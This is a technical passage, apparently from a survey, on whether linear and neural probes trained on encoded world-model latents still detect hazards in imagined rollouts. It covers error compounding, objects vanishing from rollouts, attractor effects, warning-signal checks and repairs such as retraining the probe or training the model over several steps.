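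Further evidence comes from Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, who applied one linear probe to both kinds of latent in two grid games. In the harder version of one game, Two Rooms, an agent must step on a button to open a door and reach a goal while avoiding lava. They gave a version of LeWorldModel a separate latent of 32 numbers for each cell of the grid, trained it with ten random seeds, and fitted the probe on encoded latents. F1 was 1.00 on encoded latents for every group of objects. On imagined latents, the average F1 for the two things that change, the agent's position and the door, depended heavily on the amount of training data:

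| Training trajectories | Encoded | $k=10$ | $k=20$ | $k=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

For walls, lava, the button and the goal, which never move, F1 remained at 1.00 even after 40 steps. This rules out a general failure of the probe on imagined latents. The predictor's design helps explain the stable score, because each step computes a change and adds it to the previous latent, so the predictor only has to copy cells where nothing happens. *LeHami* (2026) similarly found that a linear probe fitted on encoded latents could still read a fixed property of a pendulum, the mass of its weight, from the rollouts of every model tested.

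The lava score gives little assurance that a safety verifier would work, because the predicate "the agent is on lava" depends on the agent's position as well as the lava's. If a rollout puts the agent one cell away from its true position, the verifier can miss a fatal step even if it reads every lava cell correctly.

The decline can't be due to unforeseeable events, because both games are deterministic and each image shows the complete state, which the probe could read from the starting latent. Andreoni and colleagues also built a model that applies the exact rules of the game to the objects recognized in the first image. With 200 or more training trajectories, its F1 was 1.00 at every depth. A direct forecaster could therefore score perfectly, so the whole decline in LeWorldModel is due to the rollout or to the probe misreading imagined latents. Andreoni and colleagues attribute it to accumulating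 prediction errors, which fits the strong effect of training data. But more data might also bring imagined latents closer to the encoder's format, and they did not train a matched probe. With plenty of data, the errors can grow slowly. In a similar two-room task, the error of Singh's imagined latents rose over 15 prediction steps from 6.6% to 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

Andreoni and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel's original design, which has a single latent for the whole image. Its F1 for moving objects fell to almost zero within ten steps. However, they had to pass this design's imagined latents through an additional decoder before applying the probe, so the result includes the decoder's errors and isn't comparable with those in the table.

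The supplementary experiments in *UWM-JEPA* come closest to the full comparison for a yes-or-no property, although the property is unrelated to safety. The task was to tell whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later. In one configuration of the recurrent model, a linear probe was correct in 87% of cases on encoded latents but only 48% on imagined ones, which is worse than always giving the more common answer. A recurrent network trained directly on the task, with the same observations and actions, reached about 96%. The inputs were therefore enough to predict the answer, but the probe couldn't read it from the world model's rollout. Because the direct network learned its own encoding of the observations, its score isn't strictly an upper limit on what could be predicted from the world model's starting latent. A matched probe, trained on the imagined latents, could have shown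 whether they had lost the answer or still held it in a form the transferred probe couldn't read.

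## How imagined states go wrong and how it shows in a probe's output

A rollout feeds every predicted latent back into the predictor, so an error at one step changes the input to all later steps. The imagined latents may then drift into regions where the encoder never puts a latent, lose an object, or settle into a familiar scene that isn't the real one. A probe's scores look different in each case, and they can look normal when the rollout settles into a familiar scene.

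### How far errors can compound

Let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the imagined latent at depth $k$ and the encoded latent for the same moment. Suppose the predictor is off by at most $e$ when it starts from a correct latent, and one prediction step can stretch the distance between two latents by at most a factor $L$, known as the Lipschitz constant. At each step, the old distance grows by up to this factor and a new error comes on top:

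$$\delta_{k+1} \le L\,\delta_k + e$$

A rollout starts from an encoded latent, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Applying the rule $k$ times gives

$$\delta_k \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L = 1$, the sum is simply $ke$. For $e = 0.1$ the bound takes these values:

| $L$ | $k=5$ | $k=15$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 3.18 | 116 |

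A linear probe whose weight vector has length 1 gives two latents scores that differ by at most the distance between them. If the correct score for a hazard is 1 above the threshold, the bound for $L = 1.1$ rules out a missed hazard only up to depth 7, where the bound is 0.95.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved the same bound for random transitions, using a distance between probability distributions. The bound holds with the Lipschitz constant of the learned model or of the real environment, whichever is smaller, if the one-step error stays below $e$ for every state and action. A held-out test can't establish that condition, because it measures the average error on recorded states. The version with the environment's constant also depends on the error at the imagined states, where there may be no data.

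With a valid $e$, the bound usually overstates the real drift. $L$ is the largest stretch at any state in any direction, but a typical error also has components that the next step shrinks. The bound also assumes that every new error adds in full to the old ones. If $L = 1$ and the errors point in independent directions, the typical distance after 15 steps is $0.1\sqrt{15} = 0.39$ instead of 1.5. Asadi and colleagues show that deterministic linear models can reach the bound, but world models are seldom both deterministic and linear.

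Latents also occupy a limited region, so the distance between imagined and true latents can't grow forever. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* measured this distance in models of a chaotic physical system, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between the latents of two unrelated states. In the standard model, the distance reached 0.39 after 39 steps and later leveled off near 1. A verifier can't rely on imagined latents at that level, because they are no more related to the real state than randomly chosen ones. If 1% of states are unsafe, a probe reading such latents will call almost everything safe.

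### Differences between architectures

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, compared four kinds of world model on the same randomly collected episodes. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted 90 more. The neural ODE in this comparison learns how fast the state changes and adds up the changes over time, while the diffusion model refines a noisy sequence into a prediction. Some of the mean squared errors were:

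| Model | Pong | Spinning top | Steady rotation | Stacking with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 1,095 | 342 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| Transformer | 546 | 64 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| Neural ODE | 2,684 | 0.63 | 0.00000013 | 0.095 |
| Diffusion | 333 | 2.3 | 0.0012 | 0.227 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the neural ODE and the diffusion model are the most accurate overall, but the neural ODE did worst on Pong and the diffusion model did worst on stacking. The neural ODE's error started very low, then grew exponentially with depth, as in the bound with $L$ above 1. The other models' errors changed less. Li and colleagues suggest that these models gradually lose information about the starting state and rely instead on the general dynamics they learned, in which case a flat error curve can be a sign of this loss.

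On the spinning-top task, the error even fell with depth, probably because the top comes to rest and is then easy to predict. The error in a safety test can fall for the same reason if many of its late steps show a car that has already stopped.

The models in this comparison received the full physical state, so the results don't cover image encoders. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three models on images of the pole-balancing task and measured how well imagined latents at depth 10 matched the encoded ones. R² was 0.97 for LeWorldModel, 0.64 for DreamerV3 and 0.30 for TD-MPC2, an agent whose world model learns from rewards and values instead of reconstructing images. Errors in the decoded cart and pole velocities were largest when the system moved fastest. Many safety predicates also change during fast motion, so an average over all states can understate the error where those predicates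 change.

### Latents that leave the encoded region

Training a probe on encoded latents constrains its output only in the region where those latents lie. Outside that region, a linear probe's logit keeps changing linearly. If a latent drifts twice as far along the probe's direction, a logit of 2 becomes 4 and the predicted probability of a hazard rises from 88% to 98% without any new evidence. A neural-network probe may jump between "clear" and "unsafe" from one step to the next. With both kinds of probe, the scores of safe and unsafe scenes spread out, and some fall outside the range the probe produced on encoded latents.

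Errors in a rollout can produce false alarms as well as missed hazards. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) started imagined driving rollouts from 512 recorded trajectories and gave the model the recorded actions. The predicted rewards included more extreme negative values than the real ones, so the model overestimated collisions and departures from the road. The study doesn't establish that the latents had left the encoded region.

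Leaving the region may also do no harm. In *VPFlow* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot planned a route through a maze using a world model trained to predict values, meaning how close a state is to the goal. Over 16 steps, the model's imagined latents moved well away from the encoded ones, but the robot could still reach its goals because the values of the two sets of latents stayed close. A safety probe could also be unaffected if the latents drift in directions that don't affect its output.

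### Objects that disappear

When a deterministic predictor that averages over possible futures loses track of an obstacle, its output moves toward the most common scene, which is usually a clear road. Suppose an obstacle scene has a hazard score of 2 at the start, clear scenes have 0, and 1% of scenes contain an obstacle, so that the average score is 0.02. If each step keeps 90% of the difference from the average, the obstacle's score at depth $k$ is

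$$s_k = 0.02 + 1.98 \times 0.9^k$$

With a threshold of 1, the probe misses the obstacle from depth 7 on. The scores of clear scenes hardly change, so the false-alarm rate does not reveal the problem.

A probe's scores can change differently when the model samples its predictions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) used an environment in which the same state and action can lead to either of two places. Models that output a single prediction at first predicted a location between the two, while the model that samples from a distribution produced distinct continuations. As a growing share of such a model's rollouts drops an obstacle entirely, the obstacle scores would split into two groups instead of declining gradually.

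Imagined states can lose an object suddenly. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested the video model V-JEPA 2 on scenes in which an object goes out of sight. In one of the three model sizes, the probability that the predictor's output represented the object as present fell from 0.92 to 0.00 between the first and second steps (0.27 seconds each) after the object disappeared. In all three sizes, the probability fell below chance by the second step, although the object's presence could still be read perfectly from the encoder's latents. The predictor was filling in a hidden region of otherwise visible video, so a full rollout under planned actions may behave differently.

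Imagined states may be especially likely to omit or misplace objects that don't matter for the task. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) decoded imagined latents into images and found that distracting objects were almost completely missing in a block-pushing task. In a lifting task they were missing or in the wrong place, which the paper attributes partly to the decoder. The training loss may barely distinguish between a distractor and an obstacle that seldom appears in the training data and seldom affects the reward.

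### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice. They tested RSSM agents with either continuous or discrete latents on four movement tasks (swinging up a pole, a running cheetah, a hopper and a running walker), using five seeds per task. Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent, and their disagreement served as the warning signal.

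For each training run, Berger and colleagues chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten closed-loop rollouts of 50 steps from each and compared the body position decoded from the imagined latents with the position in the simulator.

The position error, the distance between the imagined body and the real one, grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same low level. Some of this fall is expected, since states chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones, but that doesn't explain why disagreement stayed low while the error grew. By contrast, one-step predictions from observation-updated latents were accurate from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts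 their error shrank as observations came in.

Berger and colleagues explain the result with an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions pull a rollout back toward states that were common in training. Two-dimensional plots of the latents fit this explanation, because rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the most common paths. In contrast, rollouts from an ensemble that predicts body states directly became unstable, and the ensemble's uncertainty rose. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as observations, not definitive findings, and two-dimensional plots can make distant latents look close. The position decoder is also a kind of probe, so part of the measured error could come from errors in decoding.

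Their reward results are the closest to a safety reading. The model's one-step reward predictions were accurate, but across 1,000 starts per training run, it systematically predicted higher rewards for these rollouts than the same actions earned in the simulator. The familiar states seem to be those of an agent doing well. If a driving model has learned mostly from careful drivers, its rollouts would similarly drift back to safe driving. The probe would then give a normal, confident "clear" for a plan that ends in a crash. No one has yet tested this with a safety predicate, and the rollouts of a model trained on many crashes might drift toward crashes instead.

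*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* reports a related failure in DreamerV3's model of a walking robot. The study varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. In the simulator, the trained policy's average reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. For the imagined rollouts, the world model received five observations from the altered environment and predicted the rest of a 64-step sequence.

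The study measured how far the body's vertical motion at each step departed from motion at constant velocity. In the simulator, this departure grew as friction fell, with a slope of −0.22 on logarithmic scales (95% interval −0.30 to −0.14). In the imagined motion, it did not detectably change with friction, with a slope of −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08). Real sequences contained spikes where the feet hit the ground, at times that depended on friction, while imagined sequences were smooth after the first step or two, whatever the friction.

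The main result comes from one checkpoint. Two further training runs gave the same flat response. So did a model trained with friction varying over the whole range, which could therefore have learned its effect, but the uncertainty was too large to establish that this model's slope differed from the simulator's. All the results concern one robot and one family of world models. The five observations cover only 125 milliseconds, less than a full stride, and may contain too little evidence of friction for any model to respond to it.

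The study didn't test a probe for "the robot is upright" or count imagined falls. If the imagined robot keeps walking on a slippery floor where the real robot falls, such a probe would classify the imagined state correctly but miss the real fall. Retraining the probe could not fix this unless the latents contained some information about the friction.

### What the warning signals miss

A verifier might try to detect these failures at run time, when it has no real future frame to compare with. Three signals are available: the distance from the imagined latent to known encoded latents, the ensemble's disagreement, and the probe's own confidence. The failures described above would probably affect them as follows:

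| Failure | Probe scores | Distance | Disagreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents leave the encoded region | Both classes spread out, with extreme values | High | Usually high | Often high, even when wrong |
| An object disappears | Unsafe scores move toward clear ones | Can be low | Can be low | Dips near the threshold, then recovers |
| Rollout returns to a familiar scene | Normal | Low | Low | High |

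The simplest distance check measures how far an imagined latent lies from its nearest neighbors among encoded training latents. If the model has a decoder, *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to decode the latent, encode the result again, and compare the next predictions from the original and re-encoded latents. A large difference suggests that the original latent has left the region the encoder produces. But a latent that depicts an ordinary scene passes both checks, even if the scene is wrong.

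*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trained a more specific detector on real transitions to judge whether a predicted latent could plausibly follow the one before it. In two simulated navigation environments, the detector separated predictions with above-median error from the rest with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a Gaussian fitted to valid latents. It can't detect an error that turns one valid next state into another. The errors were also local. Deep in a rollout, the most suspicious fifth of the image patches accounted for over 80% of the total error, so an average over the whole latent can hide a large error in the few patches that show an obstacle.

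Even the distance between the imagined latent and the true one, which a tester can measure afterward, is a poor guide to individual reading errors. Cheung and He found that this distance was correlated with the average reading error across versions of a model. For individual predictions, however, the correlation was about 0.01 in a block-pushing task, −0.01 in a cube-moving task, and between 0.34 and 0.59 in a simple navigation task.

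A probe may give wrong output even when the imagined latent is roughly right overall, because it reads only a few directions of the latent. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares how changing a simulated cheetah's actions affects the simulator and three LeWorldModel checkpoints after five steps. The overall change in the imagined latents pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part that encoded the cheetah's speed was almost at right angles to the correct change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate. Five models of another type didn't fail this badly, and in a second task only one of three LeWorldModel checkpoints did.

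Some safety filters block actions when the networks in an ensemble disagree, but the networks can all agree on a wrong prediction. In Vakalis's DreamerV3 experiments, disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but poorly further from it.

The signal can work better for models that predict physical states directly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested an ensemble that predicts the sensor readings of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, higher than that of rollout depth alone. But the disagreement was much too small. An interval of one standard deviation around the prediction should contain the true value 68% of the time, but contained it only 4.6% of the time. The released code gives every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so their differences can't build up.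 When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. A disagreement threshold chosen at depth 1 could therefore be far too lenient later in a rollout, even if disagreement ranks the errors well.

A probe's confidence is the distance of its score from the threshold. It measures how typical a latent is of one class, but doesn't indicate whether the rollout depicts the right scene. In the example of the disappearing obstacle, confidence is low only around depths 6 to 8, as the score crosses the threshold. By depth 20 the score is 0.26 and the probe's confidence is high again, but its prediction is now wrong.

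### Checks at each depth

A tester can look for all of these failures with the paired test set, one depth at a time. A good first step is to plot separate histograms of the probe's scores for safe and unsafe outcomes, alongside the scores of the encoded partners. If both classes' scores spread far beyond the encoded ones, the latents have probably left the familiar region. If only the unsafe scores move toward "clear" or split into two groups, the hazard has vanished from the rollout or was never predictable, and the direct forecaster can help distinguish these two cases.

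Content labels help identify a return to familiar scenes. If the histograms look normal when sorted by what the latent depicts but overlap when sorted by what really happened, the probe works and the rollout is wrong. Plotting the score along individual rollouts also helps, because a stationary obstacle shouldn't appear, vanish and reappear within half a second.

The next check is a classifier that tries to tell encoded latents from imagined ones. It needs equal numbers of both at each depth, and the encoded latents should come from the same moments as the imagined ones, because otherwise an ordinary change of scene would count as drift. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* includes this kind of control in the game Boxing, where it measures the distance from training states for both imagined and encoded real futures.

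An AUC well above 0.5 means that the two kinds of latent differ, but the difference may be harmless. For example, *ATM* (2026) points out that predicted transitions may encode the action in a model-specific form, because the predictor receives the action as an input. A classifier could use this trace to tell the latents apart even if the probe ignores it.

The AUC can also be 0.5 when the predictions are inaccurate. If a model always predicted a perfectly realistic future from a different episode, the imagined and real latents would have the same distribution. The classifier would then perform at chance, even though nearly every prediction would be wrong. Giving the classifier the starting latent as a second input lets it detect such mismatches, as long as the false future is implausible from that start.

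The most important check is how well each warning signal predicts the probe's errors. For every case, the tester records whether the verdict at the original threshold was wrong, then computes each signal's AUC for separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. Missed hazards and false alarms need separate AUCs, because a signal may detect one and not the other.

As with the probes, each of these calculations has to use only states from the same rollout depth. A verifier could use a signal that only tracks depth to trust short rollouts more, but not to decide which of two 15-step plans to reject.

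The number of errors limits how precisely a warning signal's AUC can be estimated. With 100 unsafe cases and 9 misses, the standard error for an uninformative signal is about 0.10, so only a strong signal could be distinguished from chance. It also helps to calculate how much a warning would lower the miss rate in use. For example, if the verifier rejects the 10% of plans with the strongest warning and these include half of the missed hazards, the miss rate falls from 9% to 4.5%. Rejecting 10% of plans at random would lower it to 8.1%.

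Combining several signals can make warnings less accurate. Vakalis added a measure of how well the training data covered a state to the ensemble's disagreement, fixed the combined score, and applied it to new groups of cases. In both directions of transfer, the combined score ranked errors less accurately than disagreement alone. A combined warning therefore needs its own test on episodes that were not used to design it.

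## Repairing the probe or the world model

In the running example, where a probe misses 2% of obstacles on encoded latents and 9% on imagined ones, retraining the probe could remove about 3 of the 7 extra percentage points, and improving the world model could remove 1 more. Removing the last 3 would require a new observation. Improving the world model would take the most resources here and reduce the miss rate the least.

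| Result of the comparison | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched and transferred probes have the same AUC, but the old threshold misses more hazards | Scores have shifted or shrunk | A new threshold or a rescaled score for each depth |
| Matched probe has a higher AUC than the transferred probe | The probe misreads imagined latents | Retrain the probe on imagined latents |
| Direct forecaster beats the matched probe | The rollout loses information | Change the world model, shorten the rollout or observe again |
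| Encoded probe beats the direct forecaster | The starting latent doesn't determine the outcome | Observe again, or choose a plan that is safe either way |

### Rescaling the scores

The cheapest repair leaves the probe alone and converts its score $s$ into a probability separately at each depth $k$:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_k s + b_k)}}$$

The tester fits the two numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$ to outcome labels from episodes reserved for this fit. This corrects a uniform shift or shrinkage in the probe's scores and needs much less data than training a new probe. But as long as $a_k$ is positive, the correction doesn't change how the scores are ranked at that depth. The CARLA obstacle probe would therefore still miss about four in five obstacles at depth 15 with a 5% false alarm rate.

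For a continuous reading, such as a speed, a tester can estimate how much rescaling could help. The mean squared error of the readings $\hat{y}$ against the true values $y$ has three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_{\hat{y}} - \mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_{\hat{y}} - \sigma_y)^2 + 2\,\sigma_{\hat{y}}\,\sigma_y\,(1 - r)$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma$ a standard deviation and $r$ the correlation between readings and true values. The three parts of the error are a constant offset, a wrong spread and a loss of correlation. Rescaling can remove the offset and correct the spread, but it can't raise the correlation.

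*LeHami* splits the error in this way for a simulated pendulum that conserves energy. After 30 imagined steps, loss of correlation made up 98% of the error in the velocity read from LeWorldModel's rollouts, and the readings had about the right spread. This can happen when the imagined pendulum swings as widely as the real one but drifts out of step with it. Rescaling could then lower the squared error by moving every reading toward the average, but it wouldn't help distinguish fast moments from slow ones.

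### Retraining the probe

To retrain a probe, the tester runs rollouts from episodes outside the world model's training data, saves the imagined latents at every depth the verifier uses, and fits the probe to the outcome labels. Recordings usually supply these labels, but when they don't, the tester can use the label-free adaptation that Mao and colleagues used.

The best evidence on retraining comes from Singh's study of a simple two-room environment. An agent has to reach a goal, sometimes through a door in the wall between the rooms. Its planner imagines the results of many action sequences and originally picked the one whose final latent was closest to the goal's latent. But when the true distance to the goal exceeded about 120 units in the arena, the latent distance shrank as the true distance grew, so the planner could improve its score by moving the agent away from the goal.

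Singh replaced the latent distance with a small network that estimates how many frames apart two states are. It learned from pairs of encoded frames in recorded episodes. During planning, however, one latent in each pair is imagined. Singh measured the effect with two sets of trained weights for the same world-model design, one from a reproduction and one released by the original developers:

| | Reproduction | Original weights |
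|---|---|---|
| World model's one-step prediction error | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Network trained on encoded frames: error on encoded pairs | 12.47 frames | 10.37 frames |
| Same network: error with one imagined latent | 12.86 frames (+3%) | 18.04 frames (+74%) |
| Network trained on both kinds: error on encoded pairs | not reported | 7.37 frames |
| Same network: error with one imagined latent | not reported | 8.21 frames (+11%) |

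With the reproduction's weights, the network's error was almost the same on imagined latents, so retraining seemed unnecessary. The problem appeared only with the original weights, whose predictions were less accurate. A successful transfer test therefore applies only to the weights tested.

Retraining on both kinds of latent cut the error on imagined latents from 18.04 to 8.21 frames. Matching the training data to the test doesn't explain all of this improvement, since the error on encoded pairs also fell by 29%, perhaps because the second network had more varied training pairs. A 29% reduction on imagined latents would have reduced that error only to 12.8 frames, so the further drop to 8.21 is the better evidence for training on imagined latents.

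The planning results complicate the picture. Singh also tried a linear probe that reads the agent's position, and scored each plan by the distance between its imagined final position and the goal. For goals 100 frames away, the share reached in 50 episodes was:

| Planner's measure of distance | Reproduction | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between latents | 26% | 14% |
| Between positions read by a linear probe | 88% | 70% |
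| Frames estimated by the network | 98% | 34% (after retraining) |

With the more accurate predictor, the network did best, probably because it had learned that crossing the wall takes longer, which a straight-line distance doesn't account for. With the weaker predictor, the linear probe reached twice as many goals as the retrained network. Singh attributes this to the network having to extrapolate to latents unlike its training data, which a linear probe does better.

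That explanation is plausible but untested. The two methods read different quantities, and Singh didn't measure the linear probe's error on imagined latents. The retrained network's error was only 11% higher on imagined latents than on encoded ones, which seems too little to explain such poor planning. But Singh measured that error on rollouts under recorded actions, while the planner tries many other action sequences. Retraining on recorded actions may not make a probe accurate on the latents that the planner's search produces.

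The study covers one environment, with one training run for each set of weights. It reports errors in a distance measured in frames, averaged over test pairs and not broken down by depth. A network with an average error of 8 frames might still be very good or very bad at a yes-or-no question such as whether the agent will hit the wall.

### Why a simple probe may fail more gently

A linear probe computes $s = w \cdot z + b$. If the rollout moves a latent by a drift $d$, the score changes by $w \cdot d$, so only the part of the drift along $w$ affects it. Each latent in Singh's study has 192 numbers. If the drift points in a random direction, the part along $w$ is typically $1/\sqrt{192}$, or about 7%, of its length.

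Singh's probe also used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If the encoded latents hardly vary in some direction $u$, a weight on $u$ would barely improve the fit, so the penalty keeps it close to zero. The probe's output then barely changes when imagined latents drift along $u$. Drift in this direction is likely because the encoder's output contains no examples of it.

Training constrains a neural network much less in such directions. If $u$ is zero for every encoded latent, adding $5u^2$ to the network's output leaves its training scores unchanged but adds 1.25 to the score of an imagined latent with $u = 0.5$. Penalizing the network's weights makes such terms less likely but doesn't rule them out.

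*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* reports results that fit this account. It widened the latent of a model of a chaotic physical system from 16 to 48 numbers. With a decoder trained only near encoded latents, the time that forecasts stayed accurate fell from 3.00 to 2.27 time units, but with a decoder also trained on rollouts, it rose from 4.20 to 5.67. The wider latent may have given rollouts more unfamiliar directions to drift in, although the predictor's width changed too.

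A linear probe can still fail badly if the drift runs along $w$ or if the rollout rotates the latents. It also can't read information that the latent stores nonlinearly. It is therefore worth training both linear and nonlinear probes on imagined latents and comparing their miss rates at each depth, using the kinds of plans the verifier will check.

### Detectors trained on predicted latents

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the transfer problem by training a detector directly on predicted latents. The detector monitors robots during long tasks such as stacking six cubes or cooking hot dogs. The world model is an action-conditioned V-JEPA 2 with a frozen image encoder and a predictor trained on robot recordings.

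Whenever the robot's policy proposes its next few actions, the predictor computes the latent that they should lead to. A small transformer takes all the predicted latents so far and outputs a failure score. Training it requires no labels for when a failure began, because every step of an attempt receives the attempt's final label, success or failure.

Each prediction starts from recent camera images, so the detector never reads a latent from deep in a rollout. It is a matched probe for a single depth, one group of actions ahead. These are its AUCs for telling failed attempts from successful ones, next to the best of the other detectors in each test:

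| Test | Foresight | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (simulated tabletop tasks) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long (longer tabletop tasks) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (simulated household tasks) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ReactorX arm, ACT policy | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReactorX arm, π0.5 policy | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ReactorX arm, SmolVLA policy | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Franka arm, GR00T N1.5 policy | 0.89 | 0.88 |

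Predicted latents clearly contain useful information about failures, but most of Foresight's leads over the other detectors are small. None of those detectors was trained on encoded latents and then applied to predicted ones, so the table can't show how much Foresight gained by avoiding that transfer.

Some of its success may also come from timing. The transformer receives each step's position in the attempt, and the AUC is computed from each attempt's highest score. If successful attempts end early and failed ones run until a time limit, a detector can do well by giving late steps a high score. The attempts on the ReactorX arm all lasted about equally long, so timing is a less likely explanation there.

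The predictor was trained on all the recordings outside the test set, including those used to train the detector. Its predictions may therefore be less accurate for the test episodes than for the episodes the detector was trained on. Predicting each of the detector's training episodes with a predictor that wasn't trained on it would avoid this mismatch.

A matched detector can also overfit to the policy it was trained on. Foresight had an AUC of 0.94 when trained on attempts by π0.5 and tested on attempts by ACT, but only 0.56 when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a missed grasp, and that a detector trained on ACT's attempts mistakes these recoveries for failures.

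### Frozen classifiers inside rollouts

Several recent robot-learning systems rely on a transferred probe. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) improves a robot's behavior through practice in imagined rollouts. The reward comes from a task-completion classifier that is trained on encoded latents of demonstrations and then frozen. The system applies the classifier at every imagined step, up to 36 predictions deep, and ends the rollout when its confidence passes 0.9.

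The classifier comes from *DiWA* (2025), where it had an average precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.98 on encoded latents from eight simulated tasks. When Tharwat and colleagues trained each task separately, the simulated robot's average success rose from 63.7% to 79.8% after it practiced with the classifier. On a real robot, success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, with 20 attempts per task.

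These gains strongly suggest that the classifier works at least partly on imagined latents, but they don't measure its error rate. If it wrongly reported success in a tenth of imagined failures, the robot could still learn, because better behavior would still earn more reward on average. A verifier that passed a tenth of dangerous plans would be much harder to accept.

On another set of tasks, Tharwat and colleagues decided the world model wasn't accurate enough for policies to practice in. They trained policies to imitate either real demonstrations or the world model's replays of the same demonstrations. On tasks the model had not seen, policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, and those trained on replays 19.6%. The researchers therefore had the policies learn these tasks by acting in the benchmark's simulator, which supplied real outcomes.

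*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) similarly uses a reward head from an earlier training phase to label imagined rollouts. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a success detector on encoded latents and apply it to predicted ones. They also tried rewarding estimated progress toward the goal, but it worked poorly. They suspect that the progress estimator, trained only on a small set of expert demonstrations, was unreliable on unfamiliar states. A hazard probe trained only on careful driving could have the same weakness.

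### Training the world model over several steps

If the rollout no longer represents the hazard, no probe can recover it. Most proposed repairs to the world model train it under conditions closer to its later use, when it must continue from its own predictions. An early example is PlaNet's latent overshooting, which applies a loss over several prediction distances. Hafner and colleagues left it out of their final agent. They also considered decoding rollouts into images during training, but judged that this would take too much computation.

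MuZero, a game-playing agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019, runs its model forward several steps during training and trains its reward, value and policy heads on the resulting states. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that MuZero's latents don't have to reconstruct the observation. The control agent TD-MPC2 also trains reward and value heads on unrolled latents. These heads are in effect matched probes for reward and value instead of safety.

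Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards even though their imagined latents departed from the encoded ones within a few steps. One explanation they offer is that the policy and value networks have learned to compensate for the inaccurate rollouts. A separate collision probe trained on encoded latents could not learn to do this.

Newer models often add a loss on the rollout itself. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the training loss for a sequence of $T$ encoded latents is

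$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\gamma_1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \lVert \hat{z}_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1 + \gamma_2 \sum_{j=2}^{T-1} \lVert F(a_{1:j};\, z_1) - z_{j+1} \rVert_1$$

The term with weight $\gamma_1$ trains one-step predictions from encoded latents. In the other term, $F(a_{1:j}; z_1)$ is the latent the model reaches after $j$ actions from $z_1$ without further observations, so the loss also penalizes errors that build up over those steps.

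This makes rollouts more accurate on average, but it won't necessarily preserve a hazard, because a small obstacle still contributes little to the sum. Chance events can also be lost. The best single prediction under an absolute error is the median, which leaves out a pedestrian who steps into the road in only 10% of cases.

*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction* trains the decoder on imagined latents as well as encoded ones. This kept forecasts from a single starting state below a fixed error limit for 6.97 time units instead of 3.87, without adding parameters.

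Part of this gain came from the retrained decoder, which was more accurate on imagined latents equally far from their encoded partners. At a distance of 0.3, the decoding error fell by 26%, from 0.38 to 0.28, but at 0.4 it fell by only 10%, from 0.52 to 0.47. The imagined latents also stayed somewhat closer to the encoded ones, because the new loss trained the encoder and predictor too. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed.

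**Adding noise.** Developers can also train a predictor on slightly wrong inputs by adding random noise to the latents it receives. In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), a model trained on noisy past latents kept its image quality over long rollouts, while the quality of a model trained on clean latents collapsed.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds mild noise to recent frames but keeps the first frame clean as a reference for the scene. After 512 frames, its model's images were closer to the real ones than those of three other models. The models also differed in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

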